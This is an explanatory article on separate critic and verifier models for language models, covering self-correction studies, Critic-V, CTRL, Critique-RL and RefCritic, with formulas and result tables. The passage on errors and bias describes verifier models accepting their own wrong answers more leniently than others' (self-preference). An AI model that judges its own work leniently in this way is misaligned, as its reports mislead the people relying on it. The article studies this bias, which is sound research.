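# Separate critics for reasoning models: how they are built and whether separation reduces bias

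## What a critic is and what can be separated from the generator

In current language model research, a critic is a model call that examines an output and writes feedback on it. The generator is the call that produced the output, and the two calls may use the same model or different ones. A critic that mainly produces a verdict or score is usually called a verifier. Developers add critics to catch the generator's mistakes, and many believe that critics do this better when they are separate from the generator.

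A maze puzzle shows what can go wrong without such distance. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, built 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and had models solve them by clicking and dragging on screenshots. In one puzzle, a runner stands at the top of a flat maze of light paths between dark walls, and the player must click the one gem that the runner can reach. The model Qwen3.8-Max wrote that an open passage led straight down from the runner's corridor to the middle gem. In fact, an unbroken wall runs under the corridor, which turns down only near the right edge and leads to a different gem. The model then looked at a new screenshot, repeated the misreading with the comment "Good," and submitted the middle gem.

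The case resembles many others in the same data. Ding and colleagues took all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models on one set of puzzles and traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, often a misread screen. The model questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but had dropped it by the end in only 7.5%. In 74%, it reported a detail that was not in the screenshot. Claude Opus 5.5 did the labeling, and an author who checked 50 attempts agreed with 92% of its labels. The sample excludes any attempt in which a model doubted a misreading, corrected it and solved the puzzle, so these percentages do not measure how often self-checking works.

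### Reasoning models and the critique loop

Qwen3.8-Max is a reasoning model, which means it writes an intermediate text, called the thinking trace, before its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The traces often run to thousands of words and contain much checking and backtracking, so these models might seem to have a built-in critic.

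*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this checking achieves. The study collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five math benchmarks and marked every point where a trace reached a candidate answer. In over 90% of cases, the text between one candidate and the next only confirmed the earlier answer. Much of that confirmation was appropriate, since many of the first answers were right. For most models, the text turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. Everything after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

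Reasoning models check their work more effectively midway than after they reach an answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues mapped 1,260 traces step by step. They found about 19 local checks per trace, in which the model reviews a step it has just written, and about six checks of the finished answer. When a local check overturned a step, the replacement was more likely to be correct and to feed into a correct final answer. So reasoning models do catch their own mistakes, but they seldom overturn an answer once they have one, which is when most critics are applied.

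The generator and critic usually work in a loop. The generator produces an answer, the critic writes feedback on it, and the generator revises the answer using the feedback, a step called refinement. The loop ends when the critic finds no more problems or after a set number of rounds.

### An old name with a new meaning

The word "critic" comes from an older line of work on machines that learn from rewards. Bernie Widrow introduced the term in a 1973 paper, according to *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*. The pairing of an actor with a critic goes back to a two-part system for balancing a pole that Barto and colleagues described in 1983, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. The actor is the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. The critic is a value function V(s), an estimate of the total reward that the actor can expect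 from situation s onward. After each action the method computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than the critic had estimated. The method uses δ both to move the critic's estimate toward what happened and to change the actor's weights so that the action becomes more likely, or less likely if δ was negative. The critic helps because rewards are noisy, and learning a value function alongside the policy reduces the variance of the updates, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

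In a language-model loop, the critic writes sentences that the generator reads as part of its next prompt, and usually no weights change. *Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) borrows the actor-critic vocabulary for a critic of this kind, trained on deliberately inserted errors. In the older actor-critic methods, the critic was part of the actor's training and was fitted to the actor's own experience. It was not expected to give an impartial second opinion, so the borrowed name doesn't show whether a language-model critic judges independently.

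### Self-criticism in 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop a very simple form, with one model, no training and a prompt for each step. Write M for the model, x for the task, p for a prompt and ‖ for joining texts together:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

The model answers, comments on its answer, and then rewrites it with all earlier drafts and comments in view. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses, which is based on preference judgments, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Scores on grade-school math barely changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of instances, ChatGPT's feedback on the math answers was that everything looked good. Math scores rose by more than five points when an outside source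 indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without outside feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point in math, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of loop. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop; with that help, GPT-3.5's math score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

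They also accounted for the number of model calls, because a critique loop uses several, and several calls can raise accuracy without any critique. In their test, a debate among copies of one model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

These two failures are opposites. ChatGPT's feedback in *Self-Refine* approved nearly everything. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to look for problems, and when it changed a math answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. A plausible reading is that a model that can barely tell right solutions from wrong ones tends to give whichever verdict the prompt encourages.

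Both works study models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which predate reasoning models, so their results provide little evidence of what a current model can do. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after explicit training in verification, even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately, and that this skill transfers to solutions by other models.

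### Four kinds of separation

In the maze example, the same model weights produced the answer and the check. The check took place in the same conversation, with the model's argument for the middle gem still in the context, and relied on the same reading of the picture. A designer can change each of these independently.

A *fresh context* is a new conversation that contains the output to be judged but not the conversation that produced it. Qwen3.8-Max would receive the maze and the proposed gem, but no earlier statement of its own to stay consistent with. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that a model can recognize its own errors in a new session. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered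 no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims of this kind, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. However, the new session changed more than the context, because the new question covered only a single claim, which is easier to check than a whole answer.

A fresh context does not guarantee useful feedback either. The feedback call in *Self-Refine* receives its instructions, the task and the current output, but not the exchange that produced that output, as the second formula above shows. Its math feedback was still nearly worthless. Huang and colleagues asked for the review inside the original conversation. People cite both works as evidence about "self-correction," but the two works tested different arrangements.

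With *hidden reasoning*, the critic does not see the generator's thinking or explanations. This is often combined with a fresh context, but a fresh context can still include the generator's argument for its answer, because the output may itself be an argument, such as a proof. Suppose Qwen3.8-Max had answered with the middle gem and added a sentence about the open passage leading down to it. A critic in a fresh context would read that sentence and might look for a passage in the place it described. With hidden reasoning, the critic would see only the picture and the chosen gem.

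*Separate weights* means that the critic and generator are different trained models. A different model might read the wall correctly even when given the whole transcript, or it might share the same weakness. Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by cause. Misread screenshots accounted for 57.1% of the failures, and misjudged depth was the leading cause for all three models. Models from three companies thus fail in similar ways, although the tally does not show whether they fail on the same puzzles.

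A critic has *separate evidence* when it makes its own observation or test instead of judging the same material again. For the maze, a short program could start at the runner, spread through the connected light pixels and list the gems it reaches. Qwen3.8-Max had a new screenshot, which is a much weaker test because the model still has to read it. Some of the puzzles show the result of every move, but misreading still caused 85 of the three strongest models' 129 failures on these. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photograph, checked it, and submitted it 3° off. More conclusive evidence had more effect. Among the 293 failed attempts, 6.5% ended with the correct belief, and in almost all of these the model corrected itself only when the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

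Researchers call all four arrangements "decoupled" or "independent," so readers can't tell from these terms which one a system uses. In *Critic-V*, the critic and the generator are different trained models. In *LOCI* (2026), by Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, the critic is the same model as the generator with a different prompt, and it is given the evidence but not the explanation. Both papers use both terms. The distinction matters for interpreting results because if an experiment changes the critic's model and clears its context at the same time, readers can't tell which change caused the effect.

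### Errors and bias

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts as correct. Most papers call this the false positive rate. The verifier's false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, and its precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be high even for a useless verifier. *SVSR* (2026) points out that labeling every answer correct scores well when most answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that accepts all of them has 90% accuracy, 90% precision and a 100% false acceptance rate. Precision also depends on how hard the problems are. For example, a verifier might accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. Given 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it accepts 81 right and 2 wrong, so its precision is 98%. On harder problems,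 with 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones, the same verifier accepts 9 right and 18 wrong, so its precision falls to 33%.

A single rate can mislead in the same way. The 87% that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4 covers only false claims, so a model that answered no to every question would have scored 100%.

A verifier's inaccuracy is how often it makes errors, and its bias is the direction in which those errors lean. *SVSR* compares checking an answer by solving the problem again with checking it by looking for a contradiction. Solving again was more accurate but leaned strongly toward confirming the answer, while looking for a contradiction was more balanced but more often wrong. Removing a bias can therefore reduce accuracy, a trade that a system's users may or may not want.

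Besides a general bias toward acceptance, a verifier can favor its own work. Researchers call it self-preference when a model rates its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, and self-attribution bias when it rates the same output more leniently because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Leniency of this sort is hard to establish. In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B flawed solutions to logic puzzles. It identified the reasoning as flawed in 44.1% of the solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1, but in only 17.3% of its own. They attribute the gap to a strong self-confirmation bias, but an inability to solve the puzzles could also produce such a gap. QwQ-32B's own flawed solutions were all to puzzles it had just failed, while it may well have been able to solve some of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 failed.

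*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether six models favor their own errors on medical image questions. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how permissive each verifier was overall and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more readily. Because authorship was hidden, a name on the answer cannot explain this result, but a gap in knowledge could, by causing a model to make an error and then miss it when judging.

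### How developers train critics

Many critics are ordinary models with a suitable prompt. Developers mostly use three methods to build the rest. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues a model's training on critiques written by people or stronger models, so that it learns to reproduce similar ones token by token. This works well for imitation, but according to Srivastava and Aggarwal, it does not directly optimize qualities of a whole response, such as factual reliability, unless the examples represent them well enough.

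Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Both probabilities are measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

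Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a program or another model scores them. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The group average replaces the learned value function, which is the older meaning of "critic", so a developer can train a language-model critic with GRPO without a critic in that older sense.

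## Critic-V: a critic trained on deliberately inserted errors

Models that answer questions about images often misread the image and then build their reasoning on the mistake. In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with Critic-V, a separately trained critic that reads the generator's response and lists its weaknesses. The critic and the generators had about seven billion parameters each and are small and old by current standards, but current models still misread images, as the CAPTCHA failures show. Later critics that give written feedback on answers about images adopted much of Critic-V's design or were designed to differ from it.

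### Inserting errors on purpose

Training a critic requires critiques that are known to be good. Ordinary wrong answers are a poor source because someone must first find the errors in them. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI avoided this problem with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bugs were. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the critic's scores from that model.

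Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT's critiques went to people who rated ChatGPT's output, and they often deleted comments they disagreed with. Critic-V's critiques go to another model, which may follow a mistaken comment.

Zhang and colleagues automated the procedure for images. They started from questions with known correct answers and had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into each answer. Three models (GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V) wrote critiques of the altered answers, and a formula replaced the contractors' ranking. Its main part is the Jaccard index, which compares the set G of inserted errors with the set C of errors that the critique reports:

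Jaccard(G, C) = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C|

The numerator counts the inserted errors that the critique found. The denominator counts everything in either set, so it grows with each invented fault.

One picture in the data shows a public market sign on a metal structure. In the altered answer, a giant golden octopus holds up the sign, the clock displays fortune cookie messages, and an automated voice narrates facts about the market. Suppose these are the three inserted errors. A critique that lists exactly these three has an index of 3/3 = 1. A critique that also lists two invented errors, that the metal support is artistic and that the clock displays time and messages, has an index of 3/5 = 0.6. A score for coverage alone would be the same for both. A critique that lists two of the three inserted errors and no invented ones has an index of 2/3, or about 0.67, slightly higher than the critique with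 two invented errors.

However, the index depends on how one counts the errors. The altered answer does call the support artistic, and the original answer doesn't. If that counts as a fourth inserted error, the first critique gets 3/4 = 0.75 and the second gets 4/5 = 0.8, so their order reverses.

The full score adds a rating by GPT-4o:

Score = Jaccard + 0.1 × GPT rating

The model that inserted the errors also rates each critique from 0 to 10 for completeness, accuracy and clarity. This rating can add as much to the critique's score as the index can, so a critique with an index of 0.6 and a rating of 9 scores higher than one with a perfect index and a rating of 4.

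For each item, the DPO pair used a higher-scoring critique as the preferred response and a lower-scoring one as the rejected response. Zhang and colleagues used 29,012 of these items to train a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B as the critic. Some preferred critiques were poor examples to learn from. In one item, the speed limit is 50 miles per hour and the altered answer gives 65. The preferred critique begins by stating that the limit is 65 because the road is a highway, and never marks this as false. The procedure also put at least one error into every answer, so the critic was never trained to approve a correct one.

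### The loop and its "gradient"

Critic-V uses the usual critique loop. The critic receives the question and the response and is asked to name the answer's weaknesses. The generator then receives the critique with the original question. The experiments used two rounds, so the generator revised its answer once. The critiques were short, averaging 30 to 85 tokens depending on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues describe this revision with equations from reinforcement learning, in which the critique acts as a "gradient" and a learning rate η sets the size of the update. A real gradient is a direction in which small changes to a model's weights would reduce its error. Critic-V changes only the generator's prompt. With η set to 1.0, as in the experiments, the program appends the critique to that prompt. The equations are therefore an analogy and do not guarantee that the next answer will be better.

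Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy on methods that use written feedback to improve one prompt for many questions. They deliberately based some of the feedback on wrong reference answers. If the feedback behaved like a gradient, this should have made the prompt worse, but they found no significant drop in accuracy. They think this is most likely because the feedback mostly taught general habits, such as how to format an answer. A wrong critique probably does more harm in Critic-V, where the feedback concerns a single answer.

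### Gains and one loss

Critic-V raised the score in 23 of 24 comparisons across three generators and eight benchmarks. The table gives each generator's score in percent, first alone and then with the critic.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 35.3 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 53.1 |
| MathVerse | 25.8 → 32.9 | 18.4 → 28.9 | 26.0 → 30.5 |
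| RealWorldQA | 70.1 → 74.9 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 50.7 → 63.5 |
| MMBench | 80.7 → 82.8 | 73.5 → 79.0 | 68.4 → 73.8 |
| SEEDBench | 74.7 → 76.5 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 70.1 |
| MMT-Bench | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 53.6 | 36.0 → 47.4 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 74.5 | 61.7 → 67.1 | 60.8 → 65.2 |
| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 37.1 → 41.4 | 32.2 → 38.4 |

Critic-V's effect on Qwen2-VL-7B's scores ranged from a gain of 11.8 points on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, to a loss of 4.5 points on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the loss. The critic may have caused it by objecting to correct answers, since it was trained only on flawed ones. Asking it for weaknesses would encourage this.

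The two weaker generators, DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, gained most on MathVista, but both ended at 53.1%, while Qwen2-VL-7B, the model from which the critic was trained, scored 61.4% alone. On every benchmark except MathVerse, both generators scored lower with the critic than Qwen2-VL-7B did without it. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B directly would therefore usually have worked better than using the critic with either generator.

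This pattern suggests the critic was partly passing on answers. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gets the capital of Oregon wrong, and the critic gives the correct answer, Salem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *MMC* that the critic often reveals the correct answer, so the generator's revision resembles copying.

### Inserted errors and real ones

A golden octopus is an unlikely mistake for a model looking at a market sign. McAleese and colleagues had already named the difference between inserted and natural errors as a limitation of CriticGPT, even though their contractors tried to make the inserted bugs subtle. Later experiments measured how much this difference matters.

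In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions in which an inserted mistake was followed by its correction. On Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of new inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version trained on clean solutions. For gemma-3 on multiplication, recognition fell from 83% to 20%. The inserted multiplication errors included nearly all the mistakes the models made themselves, so a lack of variety can't explain the fall. However, these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they were correcting solutions in progress rather than reviewing finished ones.

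Transfer was much better in a recent study of code. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write tests that reject wrong bug fixes, using both inserted faults and the model's own failed fixes. After training, the tests rejected 91% of programs with familiar kinds of inserted faults, 84% with unfamiliar kinds, and 79% when a model not used in training had inserted the faults. They also rejected 74% of the wrong fixes that other systems had produced naturally, up from 51% before training. But they still accepted the other 26%, compared with only 9% of programs with familiar inserted faults, so evaluating such a verifier only on the kind of errors used to train it would greatly overestimate its reliability.

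MMC avoids the problem by using the generator's own errors. A tree search extends partial solutions in several ways and records which ones reach the correct answer. Where a wrong solution diverges from a correct one, the model compares the two branches and writes a critique of the mistake. Liu and colleagues kept a critique only if the generator reached the correct answer in at least three of ten attempts to use it. Other developers have turned this idea into a training reward. Liu and colleagues also included correct solutions, paired with the critique "No corrections needed," and trained the critic to output a score that determines when the loop stops. With this critic, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 58.2% to 68.1% on MathVista, and its MMStar score did not fall.

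They report that Critic-V lowers Qwen2-VL-7B's ScienceQA score by 5.6 points, but they compare Critic-V's published result of 74.5% with their own baseline of 80.1%. Against the 73.4% baseline that Zhang and colleagues measured, the published result is a gain of 1.1 points.

OmniVerifier, a verifier that also checks images made by models, again trains on altered examples but pairs each with a correct one. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have GPT-5 change a description so that it no longer fits the image, or have an image model repaint an object in the picture. The descriptions mention only clearly visible details so that the verifier does not learn to nitpick. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct true-or-false verdicts. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 57.0% to 65.3% on a benchmark where guessing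 yields 50% and people reach 93.2%. When a correct rejection also required the right explanation, the gain was only 3.6 points (52.3% to 55.9%).

Two successors address the limits of giving only a true-or-false verdict. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adds checks on the verifier's explanations, which is another remedy for invented faults. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each description into smaller questions and has the verifier give a graded score. This version reached 68.4% on the same benchmark, while a comparable true-or-false verifier reached 67.2%.

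### Separation, training or extra compute

Critic-V's critic had separate weights and a fresh context, since its prompt contained the question and the response but no earlier conversation. It saw the same image as the generator, so it had no separate evidence, and it read everything the generator had written, including any reasoning. For open-ended questions there may have been little reasoning to read, because the prompt called for short words or phrases where possible.

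Even the weights were only modestly separate when Qwen2-VL-7B was the generator, because the critic was a fine-tuned copy of that model. Unrelated models also tend to fail in the same way on the same task. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested the visual reasoning of 24 models. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls with Qwen2-VL-7B. One used Critic-V's special prompt without any critique. In the other, *Self-Refine*, the untrained model criticized its own answers. On MathVista, the model scored 61.4% alone, 61.8% with the special prompt, 63.4% with *Self-Refine* and 73.2% with the trained critic. On MMT-Bench, *Self-Refine* lowered the score from 60.4% to 57.8%, while the trained critic raised it to 62.0%. Training made less difference on MMBench, where the score rose 1.4 points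 with *Self-Refine* and 2.1 with the trained critic. They didn't run these controls on MMStar, so it's unclear whether training caused the loss there.

MMC's ablation on MathVista supports the same conclusion. Using an untrained copy of the generator as the critic raised accuracy only from 58.2% to 58.9%. Training the critic on the generator's errors raised it to 63.3%, filtering the critiques raised it to 64.8%, and adding the stopping score raised it to 68.1%. The untrained critic also used extra model calls and had a fresh context, so neither of these explains much of the gain. A majority vote over the same number of calls would be a stricter control for compute, but neither study includes one.

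Training therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. But training also gives the critic different weights, so these experiments cannot show whether using a second model as the critic matters. Training a model as a critic can also improve its own answers. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a single model that learned to judge responses through reinforcement learning and had an average gain of 5.7% over its base model on 26 benchmarks. Training the generator this way might therefore have provided some of what Critic-V's separate critic supplied.

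The code study provides a more direct test of separate weights. Mohsin and colleagues combined the untrained and trained versions of their model in both roles and measured the share of software issues resolved:

| Generator | Verifier | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 31.9% |
| Untrained | Trained | 36.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 43.0% |

In the first and last rows, the same weights fill both roles. Those rows average 37.45%, against 37.5% for the two middle rows, which use different weights. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign here that using different weights helps in itself. Training the verifier added about 4.5 points with either generator. However, the two versions share a base model, and the verifier gets separate evidence by running tests. A verifier from an unrelated family that only reads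 the output could behave differently.

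## Critics rewarded for feedback that improves the answer

MMC kept only critiques that helped the generator reach the correct answer. Since early 2025, several research groups have used this criterion as a training reward. A program or another model scores the generator's revision, and the critic's reward depends on that score, so nobody has to label critiques as good or bad. The critic also learns from the generator's own errors, unlike Critic-V, which learned from inserted ones.

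Write x for the problem, y′ for the generator's first solution, c for the critique and y for the revised solution. Training adjusts the critic's weights θ to maximize

J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c drawn from the critic Q_θ(· | x, y′) and y from the generator π(· | x, y′, c)

The reward R(y) is 1 if the revised solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The method keeps the generator fixed and needs only its outputs, so a developer could train a critic for a model whose weights are secret.

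### CTRL: learning from programs that pass

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming problems. Its method, CTRL, uses the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as both the generator and the starting point for the critic. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The loop of critique and revision stops when the verdict is "correct."

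An untrained critic rarely writes a critique that leads to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce at first. CTRL therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues ran each solution against the problem's tests and turned the result into a hint. If the solution failed some tests, the hint gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it failed all of them, the hint was to ask for a fresh start. The model wrote a critique using the hint, and fine-tuning then taught it to write such critiques without the hint.

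The second stage uses GRPO on 18,820 problems with four solutions each. The critic writes eight critiques of a solution, the generator revises the solution once for each critique, and the tests give each revision a reward of 1 or 0. Each critique then receives an advantage:

A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, the critiques that led to them get about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that group. Xie and colleagues first tried an algorithm with a learned value function, but its estimates of critique quality were unstable.

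The table shows the results of one round of critique on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Feedback | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
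| CTRL after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

With the critic after supervised fine-tuning, the generator fixed more wrong solutions than with the untrained critic, but it also broke almost two in five of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to about one in nine. The final critic, which was given no test results, did as well as an untrained critic that was given them. After five rounds, the generator solved 16.24% of the problems with the CTRL critic and 9.21% with the untrained one.

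Xie and colleagues use a simple model to show why the ruined solutions matter so much over several rounds. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, p_cc the chance that a right solution stays right, and p_cw the chance that a wrong one becomes right. The share after another round is

p_next = p × p_cc + (1 − p) × p_cw

If p_cc and p_cw stay constant, repeated rounds bring p toward p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw). With p_cw at 0.3, that limit is 75% if p_cc is 0.9 but only 50% if p_cc is 0.7. Real loops will usually fall short of the limit because the problems still unsolved are the harder ones.

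The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, which had no part in the critic's training. On CodeContests, five rounds of the critic's feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 20.61% to 25.45%, while five rounds of self-criticism left it unchanged. The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.32% to 34.11% with the CTRL critic and to 35.54% with the untrained critic. On a set of basic exercises, the CTRL critic added only 0.27 points.

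### Verdicts and advice as two skills

CTRL rewards the critic based on the revised program and never scores its verdict directly, so reinforcement learning improved the verdicts only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning raised their macro F1 score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, from 61.19 to 68.55, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.10.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on grade-school math with three rewards, all based only on whether the generator's answers were right. Rewarding a correct revision, or an improvement over the first answer, made the critic too cautious, so it rarely spoiled a right answer but also fixed few wrong ones. The third reward gave 1 for a repaired answer and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. It made the critic too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but also spoiling more right ones. Each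 reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

The likely reason is that a verdict affects these rewards only through the generator's next answer. Suppose the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer, but the generator can't fix it. A reward for correct revisions is then 0, the same as if the critic had wrongly approved the answer. Or suppose the critic wrongly rejects a right answer, but the generator keeps it. The reward is then 1, the same as for approval, so the critic isn't penalized for its mistake.

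In one of their later tests, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered questions about mathematics, physics, engineering and finance from the TheoremQA dataset. Its first answers were right 21.63% of the time. A critic trained with CTRL's reward correctly judged whether those answers were right 21.25% of the time, about as often as a critic that approved everything. Accuracy still rose to 29.00% after revision, so much of the gain probably came from having a second attempt.

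Critique-RL trains the two skills in turn. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the truth. In the second, the reward is

r = r_refine + β₁ × r_verdict

where r_refine is 1 for a correct revision and β₁ sets the weight of the verdict. A penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. On TheoremQA, this critic's verdicts were right 51.13% of the time and accuracy after revision was 30.38%. That is a large improvement in the verdicts, but the critic must still have accepted at least a third of the wrong answers.

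The gains were larger on MATH, a set of competition problems similar to those in the training data. A Qwen2.5-7B generator scored 45.74% alone, 53.86% with a critic trained on CTRL's reward and 58.40% with a critic trained by Critique-RL. The CTRL critic's verdicts were 71.42% accurate, and the Critique-RL critic's were 85.20% accurate. Xi and colleagues also ran the loop with perfect verdicts from an answer key, so that only the advice could differ. The generator then scored 57.6% with the CTRL critic and 63.1% with the Critique-RL critic, which means that Critique-RL had improved the advice as well.

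They also controlled for compute, which the Critic-V experiments did not. They trained the same generator directly with reinforcement learning, and a majority vote over 12 of its answers scored 56.75%. A vote over four runs of answer, critique and revision, which also takes 12 model calls, scored 65.91%.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite failure, a critic whose verdicts were usually right but whose advice did little to improve answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the generator's accuracy after revision was 15.0%, compared with 14.5% when the original model criticized itself. Many of the correct verdicts rested on flawed or superficial analysis,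 and the advice was often vague.

RefCritic's reward therefore has two parts:

reward = verdict score + λ × share of refinements that are correct

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second part counts only if the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it. During training, the generator writes eight refinements for each critique.

Suppose a critique rejects a wrong solution and five of the eight refinements are correct. A verdict-only rule gives the critique a reward of 1, a refinement-only rule gives 5/8 = 0.625, and the combined rule with λ = 1 gives 1.625. The table compares this critique with two others of the same solution.

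| Critique of a wrong solution | Correct refinements | Verdict only | Refinement only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it and gives useful advice | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.625 |
| Rejects it and gives vague advice | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Accepts it but gives useful advice | 5 of 8 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |

The verdict-only rule rewards useful and vague advice equally. The refinement-only rule gives the same reward whether the critic accepts the wrong solution or rejects it. Only the combined rule ranks the first critique above the other two.

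Generating refinements takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for 300. For the Qwen generator, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 14.4% to 18.5% in the first phase and to 21.2% in the second. When they continued with λ = 0 instead, accuracy reached 19.6%. The refinement reward thus accounts for only 1.6 points of the 6.8-point gain, and the verdict reward for most of the rest. Better verdicts alone can raise accuracy because the generator revises only the answers that the critic rejects. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, served as both generator and critic, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 55.1% and then to 56.3%.

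### Tasks without an answer key

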